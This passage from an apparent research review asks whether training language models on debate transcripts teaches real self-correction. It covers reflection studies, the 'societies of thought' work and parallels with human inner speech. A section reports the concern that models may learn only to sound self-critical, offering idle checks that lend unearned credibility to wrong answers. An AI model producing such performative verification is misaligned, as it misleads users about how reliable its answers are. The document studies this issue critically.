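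On altered solutions to GSM8K problems, training shrank the model's blind spot from 97.1 to 34.7 percent. A blind spot of 97.1 percent means the untrained model overcame fewer than 3 percent of the errors in its own text. After training, the model overcame 36.3 percent. More than 98 percent of the training traces came from subjects other than maths, so the improvement can't have come simply from studying more maths problems.

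This is the best evidence here that copying text can teach something about correction. But all the test items contained errors, so the experiment doesn't show what the trained model would do to right answers. Kumar and colleagues found that training on corrections alone made a model change more of its answers, both right and wrong. The errors were also planted in the model's text rather than produced by its own reasoning.

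### Whether reflection changes the answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied natural errors in 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. Another model marked every line where a response reached a possible answer, and human checkers agreed with 94 percent of a sample of these marks. The study counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

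More than 90 percent of reflections kept the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong one. Reflection used 17 to 48 percent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easier problems, where they needed it less.

These percentages make reflection look less useful than it is. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, then checks each answer three times. If it fixes 4 of the 20 wrong answers and changes no right answers to wrong ones, only 4 of its 300 checks, or 1.3 percent, are corrections, but it has corrected 20 percent of its wrong answers. A good critic should confirm right answers, so the share of confirmations can't measure skill.

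When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3 8B at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. Letting it continue therefore removed about a fifth of its errors, unless the program that detected answers sometimes stopped the model too early.

The training experiments are stronger evidence against the idea that models learn correction from examples. Kang and colleagues cut the same kind of long trace after the first possible answer, the second and so on up to the sixth, and trained two small models on each version with the same number of tokens. Models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and reflection for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suspect that the extra reflection showed the models more ways to solve each problem, which would also explain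 why AgentArk's weaker students did well on varied traces.

They then compared traces that contained a correction with traces that only confirmed right answers, using the same 6,000 problems. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that were followed by a right one.

| Share of problems with a corrective trace | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 25 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
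| 50 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| 75 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 3.6 |

Final accuracy barely changed either. Luo and colleagues set out to prioritise corrective traces, so this result weakens the case for that part of their design. However, the traces came from Qwen3 8B, and the mismatch between its mistakes and the student models' could explain the result.

Kang and colleagues' result seems to contradict Tsui's, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Tsui compared a model trained on reflective traces with one that almost never wrote "wait". Kang and colleagues trained all their student models on reflective traces and varied only the share that contained real corrections. Training may therefore teach a habit of rechecking, which models learn about as well from traces that confirm an answer as from traces that correct one. The habit is enough to overcome many planted errors but does little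 for a model's own mistakes on hard problems.

### What the two sides can say

The training loss gives one reason to think that models learn only to sound self-critical. A student can lower its loss a good deal by learning sentences such as "let me check this step", which appear in many traces and are easy to predict, without learning to judge whether a particular step is wrong. Judgements that a particular step is wrong are rare in the traces and depend on the problem. Li and colleagues' work with damaged traces shows that this can happen. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier work in which apparent self-reflection often turned into repetition.

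This position allows that the students improve. Kang and colleagues found the improvement almost entirely in first answers. Between the versions of two models before and after reinforcement learning, first answers gained 4.6 and 7.7 points, while reflection added 0.3 and 0.1. On this view, a debate-trained student gets better at solving problems and learns to sound critical, but becomes little better at correcting its errors.

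The opposing argument is that writing "wait" can change what a model writes next, because each token becomes input for the next one. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay named after the rhetorical figure in which a speaker corrects himself, makes this argument while denying that the model has any mind to change. If the argument is right, writing out the doubt helps produce the correction, and a student model that learns to do so has learned something useful.

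Several experiments support this. In Tsui's tests, adding "Wait" after a planted error removed most of the blind spot without any training. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), researchers let a model answer, made it continue with "Wait", and then asked for its answer again. Within a few rounds, the share of right answers sometimes rose from below 5 percent to nearly 100, though in other cases it fell or stayed the same. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found features in a model's internal activity that make "wait" more or less likely. Altering these features also changed the model's reasoning, for example by making it start again or double-check.

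Clean solutions aren't always a good substitute for solutions that include reflection. Li and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on short worked solutions with almost no reflection, and its average score fell from 56.7 to about 44 percent. The short solutions came from a different source, so the lack of reflection may not fully explain the drop.

Whether the student corrects errors or only sounds self-critical depends mainly on whether its doubt is selective. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses of "wait" by whether they come before or after the jump in an answer's probability. It associates the earlier ones with rethinking, while the later ones mostly recheck a settled answer. One trace in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) contains both kinds. Two early uses of "Wait" move the model closer to the right reading of the problem. At a much later one, the model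 questions a step it has already confirmed, then produces about 700 tokens of fruitless work before giving the same answer, 49.

On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that prompting a model to reflect tended to help on questions where most of its sampled answers were wrong. On easy and medium questions where at least half of the sampled answers were right, reflection often had no effect or did harm. A model that doubted its answers selectively would avoid this problem by leaving the right ones unchanged.

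Both positions are therefore partly right. Writing "wait" can trigger a real correction, and training on text can teach a model to write it, but these experiments don't show that a student learned from the text when to write it. The mechanism is also unclear. According to *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, earlier studies of failed "aha" moments leave open whether the word is an unreliable sign, the model has no way to act on it, or both.

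### A critic with the same blind spots

Even when a student model questions its answer at the right moment, it relies on the same knowledge that produced the error. If it has learned to combine a 25 percent discount and a 10 percent tax into a 15 percent discount, it will price a 40-dollar shirt at 34 dollars instead of 33, and its review may apply the same rule. It is more likely to correct a slip, such as writing that 10 percent of 30 is 4, because it can do that calculation.

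Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, 10 through slips and 10 through false beliefs. If it catches 8 of the slips on review and none of the false beliefs, its correction rate is 40 percent, and catching every slip would raise that only to 50 percent. A different model with different false beliefs could catch some of the errors that come from the first model's false beliefs. This is the main argument for keeping a separate critic, and distillation appears to lose that advantage.

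The argument applies less to errors that a model makes only some of the time. Agent B is a copy of A and C but applied the tax correctly, so the model doesn't always make this mistake. Training toward a consensus can make such a mistake more consistent. Samanta and colleagues' student models gave their most common answer more often after training, and when that answer is wrong, a model that rechecks its work is less likely to reach a different one.

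Models leave some errors uncorrected only because the errors are in their own text, and Tsui's results help to separate these from other uncorrected errors. Tsui measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between when an error was presented as its own and when it was presented as the user's. Subtracting this difference made two models correct more of their own errors, while a random change of the same size generally had little effect. Errors of this kind don't require a separate critic, since training or relabeling the text may be enough.

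But when Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if someone else had made them, the models still missed about nine in ten. They may have missed them because they held the same false beliefs when reviewing, or because the problems were hard. Tsui did not test whether a different model could catch the same errors, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Different models seem to make different mistakes, as did the pairs that debated errors in another model's response, but it is hard to pass the benefit of these differences on to a single student. Luo and colleagues held debates among five different models and trained two students on the results. On GSM8K, Qwen3 1.7B gained about half a point from each training method, and Gemma 7B gained 1.9 to 2.7 points. When the debates were among copies of Qwen3 32B and about GSM8K questions, Qwen3 1.7B gained 0.6 to 1.6 points and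 Gemma 7B gained 12 to 15 points.

This comparison is loose because the paper doesn't report which questions the mixed group debated, and some of the group's members may have been weaker teachers. Still, it provides no evidence that mixed teachers produced a better student. A student that learns from five critics also still has only one set of weights, which will have its own blind spots.

### What an idle critique does to a reader

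Readers may take a visible check as evidence that an answer is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on which errors the check would have caught. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and a review flags half of the 20 wrong ones and none of the right ones. Of the 90 answers that pass, 80 are right, so a reader can reasonably raise their confidence from 80 to 89 percent. A review that passes every answer should leave their confidence at 80 percent, even though the two reviews may read exactly the same when they pass an answer.

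Raters in Gudibande and colleagues' study often preferred answers that merely sounded confident and correct, which suggests that many readers would give too much credit to a model that only sounds self-critical. *Artificial Epanorthosis* points out that classical rhetoric taught speakers to fake self-correction because it made them more credible. A model trained on debates could gain credibility in the same way without anyone intending it. But neither source tested how people respond to self-critique that corrects nothing, so the size of the effect is unknown.

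A reader's trust might also depend on the form of the critique. In the egg problem, a reader would probably distrust the untrained model's anxious-sounding rechecking, although its total of 27 was right every time. The trained student's calm statement that its reasoning was correct is more convincing. On another problem, the same statement could follow a wrong answer and discourage the reader from checking the arithmetic. Saunders and colleagues found that real criticisms helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. A reader who has come to rely on that help is worse off when the criticism is empty.

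Luo and colleagues warn that distilled student models may inherit unsound reasoning that looks persuasive, and that people may rely too much on that reasoning in high-stakes decisions. They recommend rigorously checking a student's correctness before deploying it.

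## Reasoning models that argue with themselves without debate training

A model can learn to argue with itself without being trained on debates. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, often raise questions and objections and change approach as they reason. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, measured how common this is and tested whether it helps. If rewarding correct answers is enough to produce this behavior, debate training may be less responsible than it seems when a student model argues with itself.

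### Counting questions and objections

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in maths, science, logic and instruction following to six models. The main comparisons pair each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length) from the same family: R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ with Qwen2.5 32B. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four behaviours in each trace: asking a question and answering it, shifting to another approach, expressing conflict (such as "Wait, that can't be right"), and reconciling conflicting views.

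The table gives the average count per trace. The adjusted gap is the percentage-point difference in the share of traces that show the behaviour more than once, controlling for the problem and trace length.

| Behaviour | R1 | V3 | Adjusted gap | QwQ | Qwen2.5 | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 6.74 | 3.07 | 34.5 | 6.68 | 2.35 | 45.9 |
| Shift of viewpoint | 3.47 | 1.09 | 21.3 | 5.41 | 0.79 | 37.8 |
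| Conflict | 3.19 | 1.50 | 1.2 | 5.27 | 0.97 | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | 1.97 | 0.61 | 19.1 | 2.52 | 0.41 | 34.4 |

Conflict is the behaviour closest to debate, but for R1 the gap almost disappears after adjusting for trace length, and what remains could be chance. The adjustment may be too strict, since objecting to a step makes a trace longer. Still, the results for this pair of models are evidence of more questions and changes of approach, but hardly of more disagreement. QwQ shows a clear gap on all four behaviours.

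The behaviours were also more common on harder problems, averaging about 6 conflicts on graduate-level science questions and 0.5 on simple true-or-false expressions. Kang and colleagues found more reflection on easy problems, but they counted only reflection after the first candidate answer, and on a hard problem much of the arguing may come before that.

Kim and colleagues estimate that conversational behaviour accounts for more than 20 percent of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy. That share is uncertain, because the supplementary text gives the unexplained advantage as 0.06 and the supplementary table gives it as 0.253. With the other behaviours held constant, each extra conflict or shift of viewpoint was associated with accuracy about 0.6 percentage points lower. The largest positive estimate was for friendly remarks, which were mostly agreement. These estimates can't show that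 conversational behaviour caused the success, because a model is likely to write "Yes, that works" when it has found the answer and to object when it is stuck.

### What counts as a voice

The claim that a trace contains several voices also depends on Gemini's judgement. Gemini counted the perspectives in each trace, filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each one, described its expertise, and marked which passages belonged to it. In a chemistry problem, it found five perspectives in R1's trace, including a sceptical "critical verifier", and one in V3's. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates from a chart that reasoning models average about 2.9 perspectives per trace and the others about 1.4.

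Gemini's instructions make it easy to find a second voice. They list "wait", "but", "however" and "let me check" as possible signs of one, along with corrections and any move from calculating to verifying, and they tell Gemini to treat each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives. Suppose a model works out the price of the 40-dollar shirt by writing "15 percent off makes 34. Wait, let me check. The tax applies to 30, so it's 33." Under these rules, a second perspective, a verifier, begins at "wait", even though one person doing the sum alone might write the same thing.

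Some of the printed examples show this. While rewriting a sentence about flinging hatred into a burning fire, V3 remarked that "burning fire" is somewhat redundant. Gemini attributed the whole passage to one voice but counted two shifts of viewpoint, a conflict and a reconciliation. Gemini also sorted passages into twelve social roles that the psychologist Robert Bales devised for studying small groups. QwQ scored far higher than its partner on negative emotional roles, but three quarters of its count was "tension", a category that includes expressing uncertainty. Antagonism was almost absent from every model's reasoning.

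Kim and colleagues compared their judge's counts of the four conversational behaviours with those of a human rater and GPT-5.2. The judge agreed reasonably well with the human, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.86, and better with GPT-5.2. This shows that people and models can apply the same definitions, but not that the definitions identify real conflicts, since a person following a definition that treats "wait" as a conflict will count it as one too.

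They also removed the speaker labels from 1,196 human debates and asked Gemini who was talking. Its estimates of the number of speakers tracked the true number closely (a rank correlation of 0.86), and it attributed 82 percent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 percent when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how often Gemini would find several speakers in a text by one person thinking hard.

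Kim and colleagues take no side on whether the traces are a conversation among simulated people or one mind simulating such a conversation. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* accepts that they measured something real but also lists less dramatic explanations. The model may have learned that certain turns of phrase are useful, or it may combine several hypotheses into one stream of text that happens to look like a conversation.

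### Strengthening a feature for surprise

Kim and colleagues tested whether conversational style affects accuracy by altering that style inside a model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns called features. They picked a feature that responds to words like "Oh!" and that Gemini summarised as marking surprise, realisation or acknowledgement. About 66 percent of the places where it was active were conversations.

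If h is the model's internal activity at a given token and d is the direction that stands for this feature, steering replaces h with

h + s × d,

where s sets the strength. The test was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, one can reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

On 1,024 Countdown problems, the model scored 27.1 percent unaltered and 54.8 percent with s set to 10. All four conversational behaviours increased, and the model made about six more checks per trace. Kim and colleagues also tried 300 random conversational features and 300 random others, and the conversational ones did better by 4.2 points on average. That difference is real but much smaller than the 27.7-point gain from the feature they had selected.

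One pair of printed traces suggests that the extra accuracy comes from checks that affect the answer, not just from the vocabulary of checking. The task was to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. The unaltered model wrote a short paragraph and gave an expression containing 2.5, 1.5 and 3, none of which it had been given. The steered model tried many combinations, rejected 25 × 3 because it had no 3, and eventually found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77).

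It is less clear that the conversational behaviours caused the doubling in accuracy. The steered trace is also far longer, and the comparison doesn't control for length. The model had learned long, exploratory reasoning from R1, and the feature may simply trigger that style, which includes words like "Oh" and "wait". Steering in the opposite direction reduced all four conversational behaviours but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points. Either the unsteered model was making little use of these behaviours, or they matter less than the doubling suggests.

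### Reward alone, and dialogue before reward

Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small base model with no instruction tuning, on Countdown using PPO, a reinforcement-learning method closely related to GRPO. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the correct format, with nothing for conversation. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent. Questions followed by answers became more common first, then conflicts and shifts of viewpoint. Shifts began to decline after about step 160, as the model needed fewer of them to reach an answer. Reconciliation barely increased.

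Kim and colleagues print a trace from step 120 as an example of two personas emerging, one that tries sums and one that reflects on how things are going. The task is to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. After eight failed attempts, the reflective voice concludes that it "might be impossible with the given numbers". It is possible, since 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14. In the third attempt the model also adds 56 and 66 and gets 112 instead of 122, and neither voice objects. At this stage, the model had the manner of two people working on a problem, and its critic was not much of a critic. (The use of "we", which Kim and colleagues take as a sign of collectivity, is also how mathematicians write when they are alone.)

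The most relevant experiment for debate distillation adds supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5 32B wrote dialogues in which two, three or four invented characters worked on Countdown problems, with an instruction not to be overly polite. Kim and colleagues kept 600 dialogues that reached the right answer and used 500 of them for training. For comparison, the same model wrote single-voice solutions to the same problems that also reached the right answer. The table shows percent accuracy at several points during the reinforcement learning that followed.

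| Student and training step | Dialogues first | Monologues first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, step 40 | 38 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, step 70 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, step 150 | 40 | 18 |

Without any fine-tuning, Qwen was at about 6 percent by step 40, according to the LessWrong essay's reading of the chart. So most of Qwen's early lead came from seeing worked solutions of any kind, and dialogue added ten points. The two fine-tuned Qwen models converged later in training, so dialogue gave Qwen only an early advantage. The Llama models did not converge, although a caption in the paper describes both pairs as converging, so dialogue may have given Llama more than an early advantage.

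The advantage of training on dialogues may not come from the separate voices. In one printed pair of examples, about common divisors, the first speaker wrongly rules out 2 and 7, the second objects, and the first admits the oversight. The monologue for the same problem contains no mistakes. If the Countdown texts differ in the same way, the dialogues also gave the student models more examples of errors and corrections, and a monologue in which one person makes and corrects mistakes might have worked as well. The advantage was larger for Llama, whose training text was already closer to a single voice because Kim and colleagues had joined the characters' turns into one block of reasoning.

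They also fine-tuned models on Countdown dialogues and then trained them to judge whether political claims were true, using 23,299 fact-checked statements. These models improved faster than models with no fine-tuning. But they didn't test models fine-tuned on monologues, so the faster improvement might have come from practice at writing out any kind of reasoning, rather than from dialogue specifically.

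The January abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* claimed an advantage over monologues. The abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, drops that claim and reports faster improvement "over base models". Abstracts get shortened for many reasons, so the omission isn't a retraction, but the comparison with base models is the safer claim.

### Dialogues that end in wrong answers

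James Evans, one of the paper's authors, made a stronger claim in an interview with VentureBeat. He said the team had also trained on dialogues leading to wrong answers, then applied reinforcement learning, and found that the model "performed just as well". He took this to mean that the habit of exploring solutions mattered most.

The paper gives no figures for this remark, and the fine-tuning experiments it describes use only dialogues that reached right answers, so the result is reported but not yet demonstrated. It isn't implausible, though. In Li and colleagues' experiments, traces with wrong final answers kept about two thirds of the gain, even without later reinforcement learning to correct the answers.

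Another reason to expect this is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. Kim and colleagues had the student make four attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, at least one of the four succeeds on about 4 percent of problems. If fine-tuning raises the success rate of each attempt to 10 percent, the share of problems with at least one success rises to 34 percent, which is enough for learning to begin. In Countdown, a student could improve this much by learning to try a combination, compare the total with the target, and try another. A dialogue can teach this practice even if the characters give up with the wrong total, and the reward later separates good attempts from bad ones.

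The same argument offers little support for stopping after fine-tuning, because a student model that copies a wrong ending and never receives a reward learns only to write that ending.

### Empty form, or a habit that reward can use

These results can be read in two ways. The first is that the student learns only the form of self-criticism. Words like "wait" lengthen the trace and lead to more attempts, which makes the model more likely to hit the target, but the objections have no particular connection to errors. The unnoticed 112 and the convergence of the two Qwen models fit this reading.

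On the second view, the form of self-argument starts as a habit and becomes a skill. The student first objects more or less at random. Reward then strengthens the traces in which an objection helped, and over many steps the student comes to object mostly where something is wrong. This view better explains why conversational behaviour increases under a reward that ignores it, and why students trained on dialogues learn quickly. Evans's result, if it holds, fits both views, because both allow that fine-tuning taught only the form and differ only over what the reward does next.

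A test with planted errors could distinguish better self-criticism from more attempts, which accuracy curves can't do. The student would continue 100 correct and 100 incorrect partial solutions, once after fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. Suppose it objects to 40 of each after fine-tuning. If it objects to 70 of the incorrect ones and 10 of the correct ones after reinforcement learning, it has learned to criticize selectively. If it still objects to 40 of each while its accuracy rises, it is only making more attempts.

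The students fine-tuned on monologues should be tested the same way once they are as accurate as those fine-tuned on dialogues. If their doubt is just as selective, the dialogues saved time but taught nothing that reward would not have taught. Fine-tuning on monologues that include mistakes and corrections, and are as long as the dialogues, would show whether the second speaker matters.

The test should also use a task other than Countdown, where the arithmetic makes every failure obvious. A total of 37 is plainly not 14, but a price of 34 dollars for the shirt looks as reasonable as 33. A habit of checking that was strengthened by reward on Countdown may be of little use for less obvious errors.

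### Debate transcripts as a starter

Questions and objections in a trained student's reasoning are not evidence that it learned them from debates, since Qwen2.5 3B began producing them without any transcripts. A designer who combines debate data with reinforcement learning therefore has to compare the result with reinforcement learning alone, as *Learning from Self-Debate* did.

Transcripts may still be useful as initial training data, particularly for a small model whose own attempts almost never succeed. Five hundred examples, far fewer than AgentArk's collection holds, were enough to speed up training here. But a single model wrote every part of those examples, and Kim and colleagues did not compare them with transcripts of debates between separate agents. Until someone does, the cheaper option is to have one model write the argument instead of running several agents.

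The order of training also matters more than most of the methods described so far allow for. *MAGDi* and the trace-copying versions of AgentArk end with imitation. If the second reading is right, the student has by then learned to object to its own reasoning, but not to tell which objections are good.

Adding a reward does not guarantee the skill either. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning improved the model's answers but did not increase how much it gained from reviewing them. The fall in shifts of viewpoint after step 160 could be an early sign of the same thing, if the student uses argument to learn a task and argues less once it has learned it. That would be good for accuracy but would not produce a permanent critic.

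## The comparison with human inner speech

People also argue with themselves, and an influential theory in psychology traces this habit to conversation. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that children first talk with other people, then to themselves aloud, and eventually to themselves in silence. Distilling a debate seems to resemble this, since it turns an exchange among several agents into the reasoning of one model. The comparison is informative only if Vygotsky's theory is sound and the two processes are alike in the ways that matter for self-criticism.

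### From conversation to silent speech

Suppose a father helps his daughter with a jigsaw puzzle by asking which pieces have a straight edge. Months later, playing among other children, she asks the same question aloud without addressing anyone. A few years after that, she asks it silently. Psychologists now use the term private speech for audible talk addressed to nobody. Vygotsky called it egocentric speech, as the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had.

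In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), Vygotsky argued that private speech turns into inner speech at around the time children start school. He found that children use private speech less and less between the ages of three and seven, but that what they do say becomes harder for a listener to follow. A habit that children were simply outgrowing should not develop new features as it fades. Vygotsky compared the loss of sound to a child who no longer counts on his fingers but still counts.

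Speech also changes its form as it moves inward. The American behaviourist John Watson thought talking to oneself gets quieter until it becomes a whisper and then silent thought. Vygotsky thought it also loses whatever the speaker already knows. People at a tram stop say "It's coming" and leave out which tram and why they are waiting, because everyone there knows. Someone thinking alone always knows the topic, so inner speech can drop the subject of a sentence and keep only what is new.

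Piaget had explained private speech differently. In his early view, young children talk this way because they can't yet take another person's point of view, and they stop as they learn to. He wrote that a child speaks to his neighbours mostly "as if he were alone" (book extract in New Learning Online's *Piaget on the Language and Thought of the Child*).

The two accounts lead to opposite predictions about how isolation affects a child's private speech. If private speech comes from too little social contact, isolation should increase it. If it is a branch of social speech that has not yet fully separated, isolation should reduce it. Vygotsky measured private speech in ordinary play and then changed the setting. Among children who were deaf or spoke another language, most of his subjects stopped using private speech, and the others used about an eighth as much. Children used about a sixth as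 much when they were among strangers, at a table in the corner, or alone in a room. They used a little under a fifth as much when they sat far apart in a large hall, had to whisper, or couldn't hear themselves over an orchestra.

These large effects favour Vygotsky's view, although he reports the ratios without the number of children, and a child might fall silent among strangers out of shyness. A gentler experiment, described in a later review, also favours his view. Children of three and four commented aloud on a sorting task more often when another person was in the room, while their mumbled, incomplete remarks were about as common whether or not someone else was there.

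Piaget first read Vygotsky's book some 25 years after its publication, long after Vygotsky had died. In *Comments on Vygotsky's critical remarks* (1962), he accepted that private speech is the starting point of inner speech, but he thought Vygotsky had underestimated how hard it is to co-ordinate different viewpoints. He had observed that children under seven each play marbles for themselves, and that all of them win. A new lecturer makes a similar mistake when he talks from his own point of view and baffles his students. Piaget thought people learn to co-ordinate viewpoints by co-operating with others, and that contact alone isn't enough.

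### Whether inner speech is a dialogue

Vygotsky classed inner speech, like writing, as monologue. The idea that inner speech preserves a second viewpoint owes more to the psychologist Charles Fernyhough, who extended Vygotsky's theory. Piaget came close to this idea when he wrote that the need to check and demonstrate a result leads adults to address their inner speech to a "hypothetical opponent".

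*Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015), a review of the research, describes Fernyhough's distinction between two forms of inner speech. Expanded inner speech keeps the turn-taking of a conversation and much of its sound. Condensed inner speech loses most of the sound and grammar, and the different viewpoints are present at once. Someone pricing the 40-dollar shirt in the expanded form might think that it costs 34 dollars, object that the tax applies to the reduced price, and reply that it must then be 33. In the condensed form, this exchange might shrink to "no, on 30". Fernyhough proposes that people normally use the condensed form and switch to the expanded one under stress or during difficult tasks.

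Many people report inner conversations. In a questionnaire developed with university students, 77.2 percent of responses indicated at least some back-and-forth inner speech, and 82.5 percent indicated inner speech that judged or motivated the person. Only 36.1 percent indicated condensed inner speech, which fits poorly with the proposal that this form is the normal one, although people may find condensed speech harder to notice.

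Estimates also depend on how researchers ask. In one study, students filled in a short questionnaire whenever a beeper went off at random, and they reported some interior monologue in about three quarters of the samples. When researchers instead train people to describe such moments and interview them in detail, they find inner speech in only 20 to 25 percent of samples, usually in complete sentences.

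Alderson-Day, Weis and colleagues (2015), in *The brain's conversation with itself*, scanned people's brains while they imagined either conversations or a single speaker. Conversations produced more activity across a wide network on both sides of the brain, so imagining a dialogue seems to involve more than imagining a monologue. But the participants imagined these conversations as part of an experiment, and the scans and questionnaires don't show that adults' inner dialogue grew out of childhood conversations or that the second voice is any good at finding mistakes.

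### What private and inner speech do

Private speech usually appears at age two or three and is most common around five. Children use more of it on harder problems, which fits the idea that it helps them. The evidence that it improves performance is more limited. In a comparison of children aged 5 to 17, the five-year-olds did better on tasks when they talked aloud more, but the older children did not.

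Experimenters test whether silent speech has an effect by trying to block it. Participants repeat a word or the days of the week while they work on a problem. In a comparison condition they tap a foot instead, which shows how much of the harm comes from doing two things at once. In one such experiment, children solved the Tower of London, a puzzle in which they moved rings between poles to match a pattern. Blocking speech made them worse at it, and tapping did not have the same effect. Performance fell more in children who normally used more private speech, though this link appeared only when the experimenter had told them to plan ahead.

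Blocking inner speech makes it harder for adults to switch between arithmetic rules. The effect shrinks when the task gives a clear cue about which rule to use, so the inner speech probably serves as a reminder. One study of planning found that adults needed more moves when they couldn't talk to themselves, and another found no effect. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough conclude that inner speech doesn't appear necessary for logical reasoning, even about verbal material, because blocking it generally does no more harm than blocking spatial thought.

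That conclusion makes it harder to justify self-critical models by comparing them to people. The best-supported benefits of inner speech are in remembering what to do. Research on speaking comes somewhat closer to self-correction, because a common view in that field is that people use inner speech to check a phrase and fix it before they say it. But catching a slip in a tongue-twister is different from noticing a mistake in reasoning, such as calculating tax on the wrong price.

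*Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) compared 46 adults who reported low levels of inner speech with 47 who reported high levels. The first group did worse on a test of verbal memory and had more trouble judging whether words rhymed. The study found no related difference in task switching, although the blocking experiments suggest that inner speech helps with it. Some participants reported tapping a different finger for each task (University of Copenhagen, 2024), which may have served as another kind of reminder.

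Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the term anendophasia for a lack of inner speech. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the differences in performance but argues that they don't show anyone lacks inner speech entirely. Either way, people who report much less inner speech can do some of the same tasks as well as people who report more.

### Learning in a group, then working alone

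Vygotsky's theory covers years of childhood, but psychologists can test the step from group to individual in a single session. In *Cognitive synergy in groups and group-to-individual transfer of decision-making competencies*, Curşeu, Meslec and colleagues (2015) tested it with 148 first-year students at a Dutch university. The students answered ten decision problems alone, then answered the same ten in groups of about four. The problems target well-known errors, such as judging how probable something is by how typical it looks. Finally, each student worked alone on ten new problems of the same kinds, so remembering the group's answers was no help.

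The students' average score rose from 3.89 to 4.47 out of ten. Curşeu and colleagues also sorted the groups by whether their joint score was higher than their members' individual scores. The pre-discussion scores in the table are the later scores minus the published gains.

| The group's joint score | Students | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below its members' average | 43 | 4.22 | 3.82 | −0.40 |
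| Above the average, below the best member | 75 | 3.97 | 4.52 | 0.55 |
| Above its best member | 26 | 3.23 | 5.67 | 2.44 |

Students improved a great deal if their group had outperformed every one of its members, and got slightly worse if their group had done badly. Among students with the same first score, those whose partners had averaged a point lower scored about 0.4 points lower at the end. Curşeu and colleagues suggest that a dominant member or a mistaken majority may have misled the better students, but they couldn't check because they didn't record the discussions. Agents A and C mislead B in much the same way when the shirt debate goes badly.

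The experiment doesn't establish that discussion caused the improvement. No students worked alone throughout, so the average gain could come from practice or from an easier second set of problems. The tests were also unreliable, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistent a test's items are with one another) of 0.43 for the first set and 0.26 for the second, far below the 0.7 that researchers usually look for. Students who were unlucky on the first set would tend to improve on the second even without discussion, and their low first scores also made it easier for their group to outscore them.

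Curşeu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the first score held constant, and members of the more successful groups still did better. But when individual scores are this noisy, a group's joint score may partly reflect how able its members already were. A better test would assign some students to work alone twice and others to work alone after a discussion. Studies of group-to-individual transfer often make this kind of comparison. Curşeu and colleagues also cite two experiments on numerical estimates in which groups' whole advantage came from their members improving individually.

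### The analogy as an argument

The comparison with debate distillation can now take the form of an argument:

People acquire inner speech by internalizing their conversations with others, and it helps them check their own thinking. Distillation trains a student model to internalize debates in a relevantly similar way, so the student should also learn to check its own thinking.

The evidence supports the first premise fairly well as a description of how children's talk changes, but less well as a claim about what causes inner speech. One objection is that children may be able to hold the sounds of words in mind at 18 months, before private speech appears. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough reply that Vygotsky's theory concerns how children come to use silent language to guide themselves, not where the ability to produce it comes from. A defender of distillation could make a similar argument about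 models. The reasoning models that Kim and colleagues studied wrote objections without any debate training, so debates would only have to teach a student model when an objection is needed.

The second premise is weaker, since the blocking experiments provide little evidence about finding errors in reasoning. The third depends on how well the parts of the two processes correspond.

A parent usually knows more than the child and responds to what the child has just done. In self-debate, the agents are copies of one model, so the other agents know no more than the student does. Stronger teachers in a recorded debate do know more, but they respond to one another's mistakes rather than the student's. Debate and Reflect comes closer to the human case because its teachers respond to the student's mistakes.

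In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Geva and Fernyhough describe how words that once regulated other people's behaviour are "turned back on the self". On that account, a child practises directing others before she directs herself. Tsui found that language models are similarly better at correcting errors in someone else's text than in their own. A student model may therefore already have some of the skill and mainly need training to apply it to its own answers.

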